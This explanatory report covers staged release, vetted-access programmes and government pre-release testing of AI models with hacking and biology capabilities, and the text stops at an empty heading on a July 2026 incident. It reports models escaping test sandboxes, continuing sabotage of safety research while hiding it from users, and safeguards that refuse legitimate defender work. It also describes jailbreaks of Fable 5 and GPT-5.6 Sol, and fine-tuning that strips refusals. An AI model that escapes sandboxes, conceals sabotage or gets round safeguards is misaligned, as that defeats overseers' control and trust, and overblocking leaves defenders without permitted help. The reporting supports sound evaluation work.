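# Early government access and notice periods before the release of dangerous-capability AI models

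## What are staged release and a government notice period?

Staged release is the practice of making an AI model available to successively larger groups instead of to everyone at once. A notice period is a set time between telling a government, or some other affected party, about something dangerous and releasing it. Developers and governments use both for models with dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could cause large-scale harm if misused, such as finding exploitable software flaws or aiding weapons work. Either practice can be used without the other. A developer may give a model to a few security firms first without telling any government, and a government may get a month's notice of a model that is then released to the whole public at once.

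### Why a release is hard to take back

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which a computer combines with a user's request to produce an answer. A developer can keep that file on its own servers and let people send requests through a website or an API (a connection for other companies' software). It can also publish the file, making the model open-weight, so that anyone with enough hardware can run it, alter it and pass it on.

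*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. Taking down the download page makes a model harder to find, but existing copies still work.

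Safeguards don't survive publication well either. Hosted models usually run behind filters that block dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can run the model without them. Refusals trained into the model last only until somebody fine-tunes it, that is, trains it further on a small set of examples. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, report that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading methods for making a model forget hazardous knowledge. Most users don't need the skill to do this, because one capable team can remove a model's safeguards and repost it for everyone else. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is more durable. For hacking, though, Casper and colleagues regard the value of such filtering as an open question, since attack and defence draw on much the same knowledge.

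A hosted release is easier to reverse, but reversing it only prevents future use. If the developer closes an account, the user still knows about any software flaws the model has already found. Users can also train a new model on a hosted model's outputs, a risk that Shevlane calls model stealing in *Structured Access* (2022).

### The stages of a release

A full sequence has five stages, and the developer's control shrinks along the way.

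| Stage | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's own staff and systems | Retrain, delay or abandon the model |
| Government access | Government testers, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) or the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) | Retrain, delay or abandon the model, with outside findings in hand |
| Vetted users | People and organisations that the developer has checked | Monitor use, close accounts, add safeguards |
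| General availability | Any customer | Monitor use and close accounts, but across a crowd of strangers |
| Published weights | Anyone with the hardware | Very little |

Few models pass through all five stages. Many never reach the last, and developers often skip the middle ones. Internal use is easy to overlook because nothing has been released yet, but a model can already be doing consequential work. A notice period tied only to public release does not cover this stage. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes among its priorities ways to inform outside authorities of internal deployments that cross regulatory thresholds.

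The Chinese developer Z.ai took GLM-5.3 through most of the sequence in two weeks and described no government stage. It announced the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it needed the time to test and strengthen its controls. Selected security partners evaluated the model first, then Z.ai opened wider access and an API, and it released the weights on 28 August. *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives the developer's own scores on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding flaws, as 84.5 for GLM-5.3 and 83.8 for Anthropic's closed model Fable 5. By those figures, Z.ai took the last, irreversible step with a model that matched the best closed models at this skill. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in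 Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly justified delaying weights on safety grounds.

A stage can also end before the developer wants it to. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later. Somebody leaked them 12 days after the hosted release, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

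### GPT-2 and structured access

Staged release goes back to GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. The company withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter model and published a 124-million-parameter version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that the company was worried people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam and phishing. OpenAI described the decision as an experiment. It accepted that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss the implications of such systems.

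In May it published a version with 355 million parameters, began calling the approach "staged release", and started sharing the two largest versions with partners in AI and security research. It released a version with 774 million parameters in August and the full model in November, nine months after the announcement.

The partners studied GPT-2's credibility and potential for misuse in that time. Cornell University researchers asked people to rate how credible its text was, and the scores rose from 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version to 6.72 and 6.91 for the two larger ones. OpenAI treated the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the largest version. A group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI said in November that it had seen "no strong evidence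 of misuse so far", but acknowledged that it couldn't know of every threat.

By August, OpenAI had already spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November others had released larger language models. OpenAI finished its schedule anyway, to give later developers a complete test case. MIT Technology Review reported that researchers had disagreed from the start, with some calling the staging a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt. The absence of visible misuse doesn't settle the disagreement, because one would expect it both if the nine months had helped people prepare and if GPT-2 had never been very dangerous.

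OpenAI's stages also differed from those in the table above. It released larger and larger models, each to everybody, whereas a developer in 2026 typically releases one model to larger and larger groups. OpenAI's sharing with partners was a closer precursor to the 2026 practice. Shevlane criticised the 2019 method because a smaller model is worse at everything, including harmless uses, and the developer cannot control what people do with it once it is published. In Shevlane's terms, GPT-2 was selective disclosure, which means publishing some information and withholding the rest.

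Shevlane's alternative is structured access, in which the developer hosts the model so that people can use it without being able to copy or inspect its weights. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting round those limits by altering the model or building their own copy. OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, was an early example. OpenAI approved users, set rules on permitted applications and monitored use.

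Shevlane argues that withholding the dangerous part of "how to" knowledge doesn't work, because no amount of such knowledge enables only the good uses. Microsoft researchers once published a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its output was often offensive. Users either couldn't run it at all or found a substitute for the missing code online and got the complete system.

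One objection to structured access is that it lets a company decide who gets a powerful tool. Shevlane replies that governments or civil society bodies could set the rules for access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes something more specific, a neutral "staged release board" that would choose who gets a model early, so that outside auditors needn't fear losing access after an unflattering report.

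The matter became urgent in April 2026, when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported that by May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview, and the White House was considering a formal role in vetting new models after spending a year dismantling AI safety rules.

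### The six parts of a notice period

Two notice periods of 30 days can differ in almost everything else. Six parts make them comparable.

1. What triggers it. A rule can use a score on a capability test, the amount of computing that went into training, or the developer's own judgement. A capability test tracks the danger most closely, but somebody has to run it before the period can begin. Tse and colleagues would set the threshold lower for open-weight models and judge them by what a skilled team could get out of them after fine-tuning.

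2. When the clock starts. It may start when the developer sends a notice or when testers have working access, which can be some time later. It may also run backwards from a planned release date. Developers often keep training a model until shortly before release, so a rule also has to say whether a changed model restarts the count. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts after any material change to the training, the tools or the form of release.

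3. How long it runs. The number can be a minimum, a maximum or a fixed term. The US executive order of June 2026, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for government access of "up to 30 days", a ceiling with no floor. A period can also depend on findings: in August 2019 OpenAI planned to publish the full GPT-2 within a few months unless a partner's research or misuse of the smaller model changed its mind.

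4. Who is told. The circle may be one agency, several governments, the makers of vulnerable software or the public. A wider circle can do more with the warning and is more likely to leak it.

5. What they may do in that time. The recipient of a bare notice learns that a model is coming and little else. If the government can also use and test the model, the notice period is an access window. Whether officials may then turn the model on their own networks, or pass what they find to private companies, is a further choice.

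6. What happens when it ends. The developer may be free to release whatever the testers found, or may need permission. Some White House officials in May 2026 wanted first access to new models without any power to block them, according to Axios. A waiting period is stricter, since the law forbids the developer to go ahead while it lasts, although it too can end without anyone's approval.

### Testing the model and preparing defences

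People want this time for testing and for preparation, and discussions often treat the two as one. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* describes OpenAI as gaining time with GPT-2 to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. Testing is meant to find out what the model can do and whether its safeguards work. Preparation means making changes outside the model so that its release does less damage.

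Testing needs a few experts with deep access, and it can lead to a decision to fix the model or not release it. How long it takes depends on what the testers are looking for. Z.ai allowed two weeks for testing. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* found no standard length for a stage, and estimated that substantial research on social effects takes several weeks, months or sometimes years.

Preparation needs many more people. For software, someone has to find each flaw, write a fix and distribute it, and then the owners of the affected machines have to install it. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) calls deliberately favouring defenders "differential access". Its options run from open promotion, for low-risk models, to "deny by default", under which only a select few defenders get the model. Deny by default is the safest option against misuse, but it leaves most defenders without the tool. Preparation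 takes a long time whichever option is chosen. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that defending the world's cyber infrastructure "might take years", while it expected AI capabilities to advance substantially within months. For a model that helps with biological work, a comparable defence would be for DNA suppliers to screen every order, which can't be done through a software update.

The nine-month staged release of GPT-2 gave enough time to measure how convincing the model's text was and to show how extremists might use it, but not to build a reliable defence. In August, OpenAI estimated that a working detector of machine-written text would likely need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. In November, its own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output. OpenAI judged that rate too low for the detector to be used on its own, but still released the model.

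So a period long enough for testing may end when the repairs have hardly begun, and one long enough for the repairs would keep a useful model from the public well after the tests were finished. Defenders also need to prepare whether or not the developer plans to release its model. Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it gave the model to defenders at once because it expected others to have the same capabilities before long.

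## How do developers give vetted users a dangerous model first?

Anthropic and OpenAI each run programmes that give vetted users more of a model's hacking abilities than the public gets. Anthropic started with a few dozen partners it had chosen and then added more, while OpenAI started with identity checks that individuals could complete online and added stricter tiers as its models grew stronger.

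### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to let organisations behind important software use Claude Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) put the first group at about 40 organisations, and Anthropic later said roughly 50. The partners searched their own code for vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could use. Anthropic scanned open-source software, whose code anyone can read and whose maintainers are often volunteers.

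On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, bringing the total to about 200. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any of these organisations' code could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new group included power, water and healthcare organisations, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got the model. Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. It also thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

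### One model in two versions

On 9 June, nine weeks after Glasswing began, Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with safeguards on, and Claude Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners with the cyber safeguards lifted.

The safeguards rely on classifiers, separate AI systems that check conversations for signs of misuse. If a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, it stops Fable 5 from answering and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. The same happens when someone seems to be collecting answers on a large scale to train a competing model. Users see a notice when the model switches. Anthropic reported that switches happened in under 5% of sessions on average.

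Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers cautious. They block clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits (code that takes advantage of flaws), and ambiguous ones, such as finding vulnerabilities. They also block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that someone who gets slightly past the classifiers should only get help with requests in this margin, where there is little to misuse.

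Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, to catch attacks that can't be detected from a single request. It said it would log all staff access to the data and would not train models on it.

Anthropic had long blocked a narrow set of questions about bioweapons, but it was no longer certain that this was enough. In one test, its models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, using unpublished gene-therapy candidates. Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models without explicit training for the task. Since the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests, including those from ordinary researchers, to Opus 4.8. It then planned a programme to give a small number of life scientists the model with the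 biology and chemistry safeguards removed and the cyber safeguards still on. This programme mainly allows useful research to continue, since biologists, unlike the Glasswing partners, have no list of flaws to repair before attackers get the same tool.

### From invitations to applications

In August Anthropic started to offer Mythos 5 indirectly, through security products that run it in the background. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that most of the risk comes from direct access, because a malicious user can steer the model. Customers of these products get only a finished result, such as a suggested patch, and can't ask for an exploit. Anthropic's own scanning tool, Claude Security, began using Mythos 5 this way for enterprise customers.

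Anthropic opened direct access to applicants in October, when it extended its Cyber Verification Program to Mythos models. Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their registration details, and all applicants describe their security work. Teams that want to practise attacks must provide more evidence. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a security testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued flaw. A small firm with neither must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and supply a recent report or client reference.

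OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two main tiers. The table compares them with Anthropic's three, as both companies' rules stood in late 2026.

| Tier | Who may apply | Work it is meant for | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | No default cap on users |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | 75 users |
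| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems such as power grids | Authorised test attacks on those systems | 25 users; review together with the US government |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Organisations and adult individuals | Code review, malware analysis, checking patches | Standard safeguards on the newest models |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Businesses | Advanced security testing and vulnerability research | Separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |

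Even after approval, Anthropic bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data, physical damage and election interference in all three of its tiers. By default, members may use the models only on their own organisation's systems, and they need separate permission to serve clients. Anthropic keeps their data to look for misuse, except for some organisations that already had an exemption. It can withdraw access at any time. It aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions.

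The newest model in the programme is Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026 alongside Fable 5.2, which is the same model with more safeguards. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Mythos 5.2 finds flaws better than its predecessor and tries less often to break out of isolated test environments. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives its score on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, as 76.3%, against 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. The general-purpose Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 67.6% on the same test, higher than Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had recently reserved for a small set of organisations. The verification programme covered Opus and Sonnet models before Mythos joined it, and it still does.

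### Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* describes automated identity checks for individuals and a limited partnership arrangement for organisations. In April, OpenAI added higher tiers and GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security tasks and can analyse a compiled program for flaws without the source code.

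OpenAI illustrated the difference with a request for a working exploit of a known flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The default GPT-5.5 either flagged the chat as a possible risk or declined, and offered to write a harmless tool that checks for vulnerable versions. With Trusted Access, the model built a vulnerable practice server and an exploit for it.

Trusted Access became part of Daybreak, which OpenAI split into Blue and Red tiers on 10 August. Daybreak Blue originally removed the filters that screen requests but left the model's trained refusals in place. For Daybreak Red, OpenAI trained a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to refuse less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares the tiers on requests for advanced work, such as bypassing a login or chaining exploits. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of these requests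 without Blue access and 2.0% with it, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. OpenAI still recommends Blue for most defenders, whose routine tasks are less sensitive.

### The phased release of GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. A model reaches that level if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and used them to run commands on the host computer.

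OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to talk it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI applies broader refusals to accounts it judges to be high-risk.

OpenAI staged access to Astra in two ways on 3 September. The model with standard safeguards went first to a limited set of Daybreak organisations, with paying customers and developers to follow "in the coming days", as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reported. The delay annoyed users, and TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for it. OpenAI gave access to Astra's advanced hacking abilities to a much smaller group of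 "alpha testers", with no published end date for the restriction. Fortune (2026) reported that the group included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

OpenAI said Daybreak Blue members would get those abilities next. At the end of November, Blue approval alone still left Astra's standard safeguards in place. Blue users got fewer refusals only inside an organisation that also had Red approval. Getting fewer refusals from the newer GPT-6.2 Astra requires running the request itself under Red. GPT-6 Cyber, the most specialised model, requires another approval in addition to Red. So the route OpenAI opened to individual defenders in February gives them access to its older models, while the strongest are for approved businesses.

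### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Glasswing partners quickly found flaws in their software, and by 22 May Anthropic had counted more than 10,000 of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the internet's delivery network, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox 150 browser, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. By October the project had verified at least 129,000 flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

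Outsiders can check only part of this. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco patch their own software without reporting each repair to Anthropic's public record. Anthropic does publish a running count for open-source software, where repairs have been much slower. In May it had reported 1,596 flaws, of which 97, or 6%, had been patched. By 2 November it had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew of patches for 629, or 12%. Still, the number of reported flaws without a known patch had roughly tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

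VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, drew a harsher conclusion. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that 217 of 37,966 findings were marked as fixed, which is under 1%. Anthropic had not yet reported many of those findings to anyone, so the percentage is a poor measure of how maintainers responded. VulnCheck has a stronger case about the records. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) says that VulnCheck's researcher had noticed in September that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws while its detailed ledger showed 202. Cornelißen compared VulnCheck's criticism with Anthropic's figures and found part of it valid and part based on a misreading.

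The quality of the findings is mixed. Independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 open-source findings that the model had rated high or critical. They confirmed 90.6% as real flaws but only 62.4% as high or critical. Garrity found a similar gap among flaws rated by both Claude and maintainers. Claude put 91.5% of them in the top two categories, while maintainers put 51.3% there. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

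Anthropic attributes the slow repairs to a shortage of people. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious bug, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies that fix their own code have moved faster. In three weeks, users of Claude Security patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities with Opus 4.7, a model that was already generally available. Controlling the code and having enough staff to change it seem to have mattered more for repairs than having access to the most powerful model.

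OpenAI has given fewer totals. Its August announcement lists discoveries that its own researchers made with GPT-5.6-Cyber, including over 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system. It also names one flaw in the Chrome browser that Google had fixed. The evidence it gives from vetted users is mainly testimonials. The security firm SpecterOps said the model took less than a day to finish work that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of intermittent effort.

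### Weak points

Safeguards block legitimate work, and vetting only partly solves this. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered only to approved users, completed just 57.3% of the advanced requests in OpenAI's test. Anthropic warns approved users that its safeguards may still refuse some allowed work. Its figure of under 5% of Fable 5 sessions doesn't show how often safeguards block legitimate security work, because it combines correct and mistaken blocks and averages security professionals with everyone else. Anthropic's Dianne Penn told Axios in June that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and expected fewer harmless requests to trigger the switch over time. OpenAI likewise said that Astra's safeguards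 would initially cause more friction than it ultimately intended.

Attempts to jailbreak the public version, or get round its safeguards, make it harder to limit dangerous capabilities to vetted users. Before Fable 5's release, over 1,000 hours of testing in Anthropic's external bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour. The UK's AISI had made progress towards one in a brief test. Researchers at Amazon then got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Their report led the US government to restrict both models within three days of release. Anthropic suspended both for all users, and Fable 5 stayed offline until 1 July.

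Anthropic replied that the Amazon method had exposed nothing unique to Mythos-class models. In its tests, weaker models found the same flaws, and even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could produce the exploit demonstration. By that account, the researchers had reached only the safety margin. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding and debugging more often. It also began drafting a common severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale would score how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Without a common scale, a company and a government can disagree about whether the same jailbreak is an emergency.

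A thief can also get around the safeguards by taking over a vetted user's account, which comes with that user's permissions. According to a VKTR headline, an unauthorised group reportedly accessed Anthropic's most dangerous model days after launch. OpenAI and Anthropic now both regulate how members log in. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since 1 September, and GPT-6 Cyber accepts API requests only from approved network addresses. For Defense Access, Anthropic limits API keys, the passwords that software uses to reach a model, to seven days and will stop allowing them on 15 December. These rules make theft harder, but they can't stop an approved employee from misusing the model. To deal with that risk, both companies depend on monitoring, and Anthropic also requires background checks for its two higher tiers.

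Small defenders have the least access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observed that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. Glasswing favoured organisations whose failure would affect millions of people, which is a sensible way to ration a scarce tool but excludes most hospitals and local utilities. The later programmes admit individuals only to the lower tiers. Anthropic and OpenAI mainly try to reach smaller organisations through the security firms those organisations already use. OpenAI lets firms such as Accenture, CrowdStrike and Cisco build its models into their products, and Anthropic is doing the same with Mythos.

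In August, Anthropic created a $35 million fund for open-source maintainers, having already donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. The fund consists of Claude usage credits, so organisations can spend it on automated scanning and patching but not on paying volunteers to review the results.

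## What do government testers do with a model before release?

Government testers measure what a model can do with its safeguards off, and then try to get past the safeguards. CAISI in the US and AISI in the UK test models under voluntary agreements and send their findings to the developer, which decides what to fix. Neither body can stop a release on its own, although other parts of the US government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026.

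### The agreements

AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, had started testing models before release by February 2024. That April, AISI and the new US AI Safety Institute agreed to test models jointly and to share research, model access and staff. The US institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The two institutes then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published the results in November and December.

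In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US institute CAISI. The Commerce Department made it the AI industry's main contact in government and told it to lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks. CAISI later renegotiated the two 2024 agreements to match the administration's priorities.

In 2025, testing became more of a back-and-forth with developers. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (brainai-pro.pages.dev, 2025), a summary of an OpenAI update, reports that the two bodies probed OpenAI's products, waited for it to strengthen the safeguards and then tested again. AISI also started to look at how models behave, not just what they can do. In November it described testing three Claude models, including a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, for unwanted behaviour. It expanded its partnership with Google DeepMind in December and announced one with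 Microsoft on 5 May 2026.

CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on the same day. NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, reported in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. The agreements cover testing before and after release and allow it in classified settings. Experts from other agencies can take part.

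The Reuters reporter Courtney Rozen found on 11 May that the link to the announcement no longer worked. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that CAISI had been ordered to take the page down while the White House worked out its AI order. The June order did not mention CAISI and told the National Security Agency and other agencies to build a classified cyber benchmark.

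CAISI examined the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 in June. In July, CAISI and AISI published a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. AlgeriaTech News, citing VentureBeat, reported that OpenAI could widen access to GPT-5.6 once CAISI had finished testing it.

### What the developer hands over

The agreement gets testers through the door, but what they can learn depends on the form of access.

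| What the developer provides | What testers can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The model as customers will get it | How the finished product behaves, including what it refuses |
| A version with safeguards reduced or removed | What the underlying model can do |
| Reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working towards an answer | Whether the model cheats, hides something or recognises a test |
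| Feedback from inside the safeguards, such as which filter blocked a request | Where the safeguards are weak |
| Information about training and internal use | Whether the model has already seen the test material, and how it has misbehaved so far |

Removing safeguards greatly changes the results of a capability test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, reports that Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit with its standard safeguards and 92% with the looser settings of Daybreak Blue. A tester with only an ordinary account would have measured Astra's refusals and learned little about its ability to write exploits. NIST says that developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards.

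Information about a model's training matters to testers because the model may have memorized the answers to a test. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI then built a second test from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. An outside tester would need to know that cutoff date to do the same.

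### Tasks, staff and the report back

Most published cyber tests use two kinds of task. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, which makes success easy to check. A cyber range is a simulated network where the model must carry out many such steps in sequence. AISI has also tested chemical and biological abilities since 2024, and OpenAI lists a CAISI biology evaluation among the outside tests of GPT-5.5.

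In safeguard testing, government testers try to get past the model's safeguards, the developer fixes the weaknesses they find, and the testers try again. This takes up the developer's staff as well as the government's, and the number of rounds depends partly on how fast the developer can make fixes.

AISI had more than 30 technical researchers in May 2024, when its tests were much simpler. A modern test produces long records of everything the model did, and somebody has to check that a success was real and that a failure wasn't caused by a broken task. AISI uses automated scanning for part of this checking and experts for the rest. In June 2026, Anthropic promised to provide US government testers with computing power and technical staff to work alongside them. This would speed up a short test but also make the testers more dependent on the company whose model they are judging.

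The developer receives the findings, and the public usually gets a summary from AISI or from the developer's system card. Companies therefore sometimes report the results of their own tests. For example, Anthropic reported CAISI's view that both the old and the new safeguards on Fable 5 were "extraordinarily strong". Any changes a developer makes under CAISI's agreements are voluntary. When the White House settled the details of its separate cyber tests in August, an official did not immediately explain how the government would report results or which metrics it would use, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026).

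### AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview

AISI published its results for Mythos Preview in April 2026, after Anthropic had announced the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* begins with capture-the-flag challenges at several levels of difficulty. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert level, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI limited the model's effort by capping each attempt at 50 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

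The harder test was "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network. It has 32 steps, from first looking around to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimated that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit.

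The model failed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. AISI interpreted this result cautiously because the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the range, so the test didn't establish whether it could attack the industrial part.

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access. AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target, because the test networks had no human defenders and little defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

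AISI did not report how long its testers had the model or any changes Anthropic made because of the test. Anthropic had already decided not to make the model generally available, so the results could not delay a public launch. The results were still useful as an outside check on Anthropic's description of the model and as a warning to organisations with poor security.

### AISI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol

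AISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol more broadly, looking at its hacking ability, safeguards and behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) summarises the results. On expert capture-the-flag tasks, Sol scored 95.0%, against 85.0% for GPT-5.5, but the margins of error were about ten points each way and overlapped. The difference was clearer on The Last Ones, which Sol completed in 7 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2. Neither model finished "Doing Life", a 23-step range with antivirus software on every machine. Sol got as far as step 21 in 3 of 10 attempts.

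For the safeguard tests, OpenAI gave AISI information an attacker would not have: the exact wording of its policies, the reasoning of the AI system that checks for dangerous answers, and live feedback on what the filters had flagged. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber work in every round, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding flaws and developing exploits, with no apparent loss of skill.

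OpenAI had already used over 700,000 GPU-hours, a measure of computing work, on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. The best one it found initially worked on 10% of tasks against the full safeguards, and OpenAI reduced that to 0%. AISI's later success suggests that skilled people with inside information can find what an automated search misses.

Before releasing the model, OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks that AISI reported. AISI expected further testing to find similar ones, but the testing was voluntary and OpenAI could release the model anyway. OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient because a jailbreak is only one of several steps an attacker needs, and because it also monitors accounts and bans some of them.

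OpenAI did not give dates for AISI's access, but it did for four private testing companies, which started on 3 June and had more than a month to test. OpenAI published the system card on 9 July, when the models were broadly available, and reported that it had dealt with everything those companies found. It had also kept testing during an earlier limited preview, so the first outside users got the model before testing was over.

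AISI tested whether Sol would sabotage AI safety research while working as a research assistant. It found no confirmed cases when it gave Sol research tasks. When AISI put Sol into situations where sabotage had already begun, Sol actively continued it in about 1% of runs, the same rate as GPT-5.5. In 76% of those cases, Sol discussed the sabotage in its reasoning but didn't disclose it to the user.

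### The July 2026 incident

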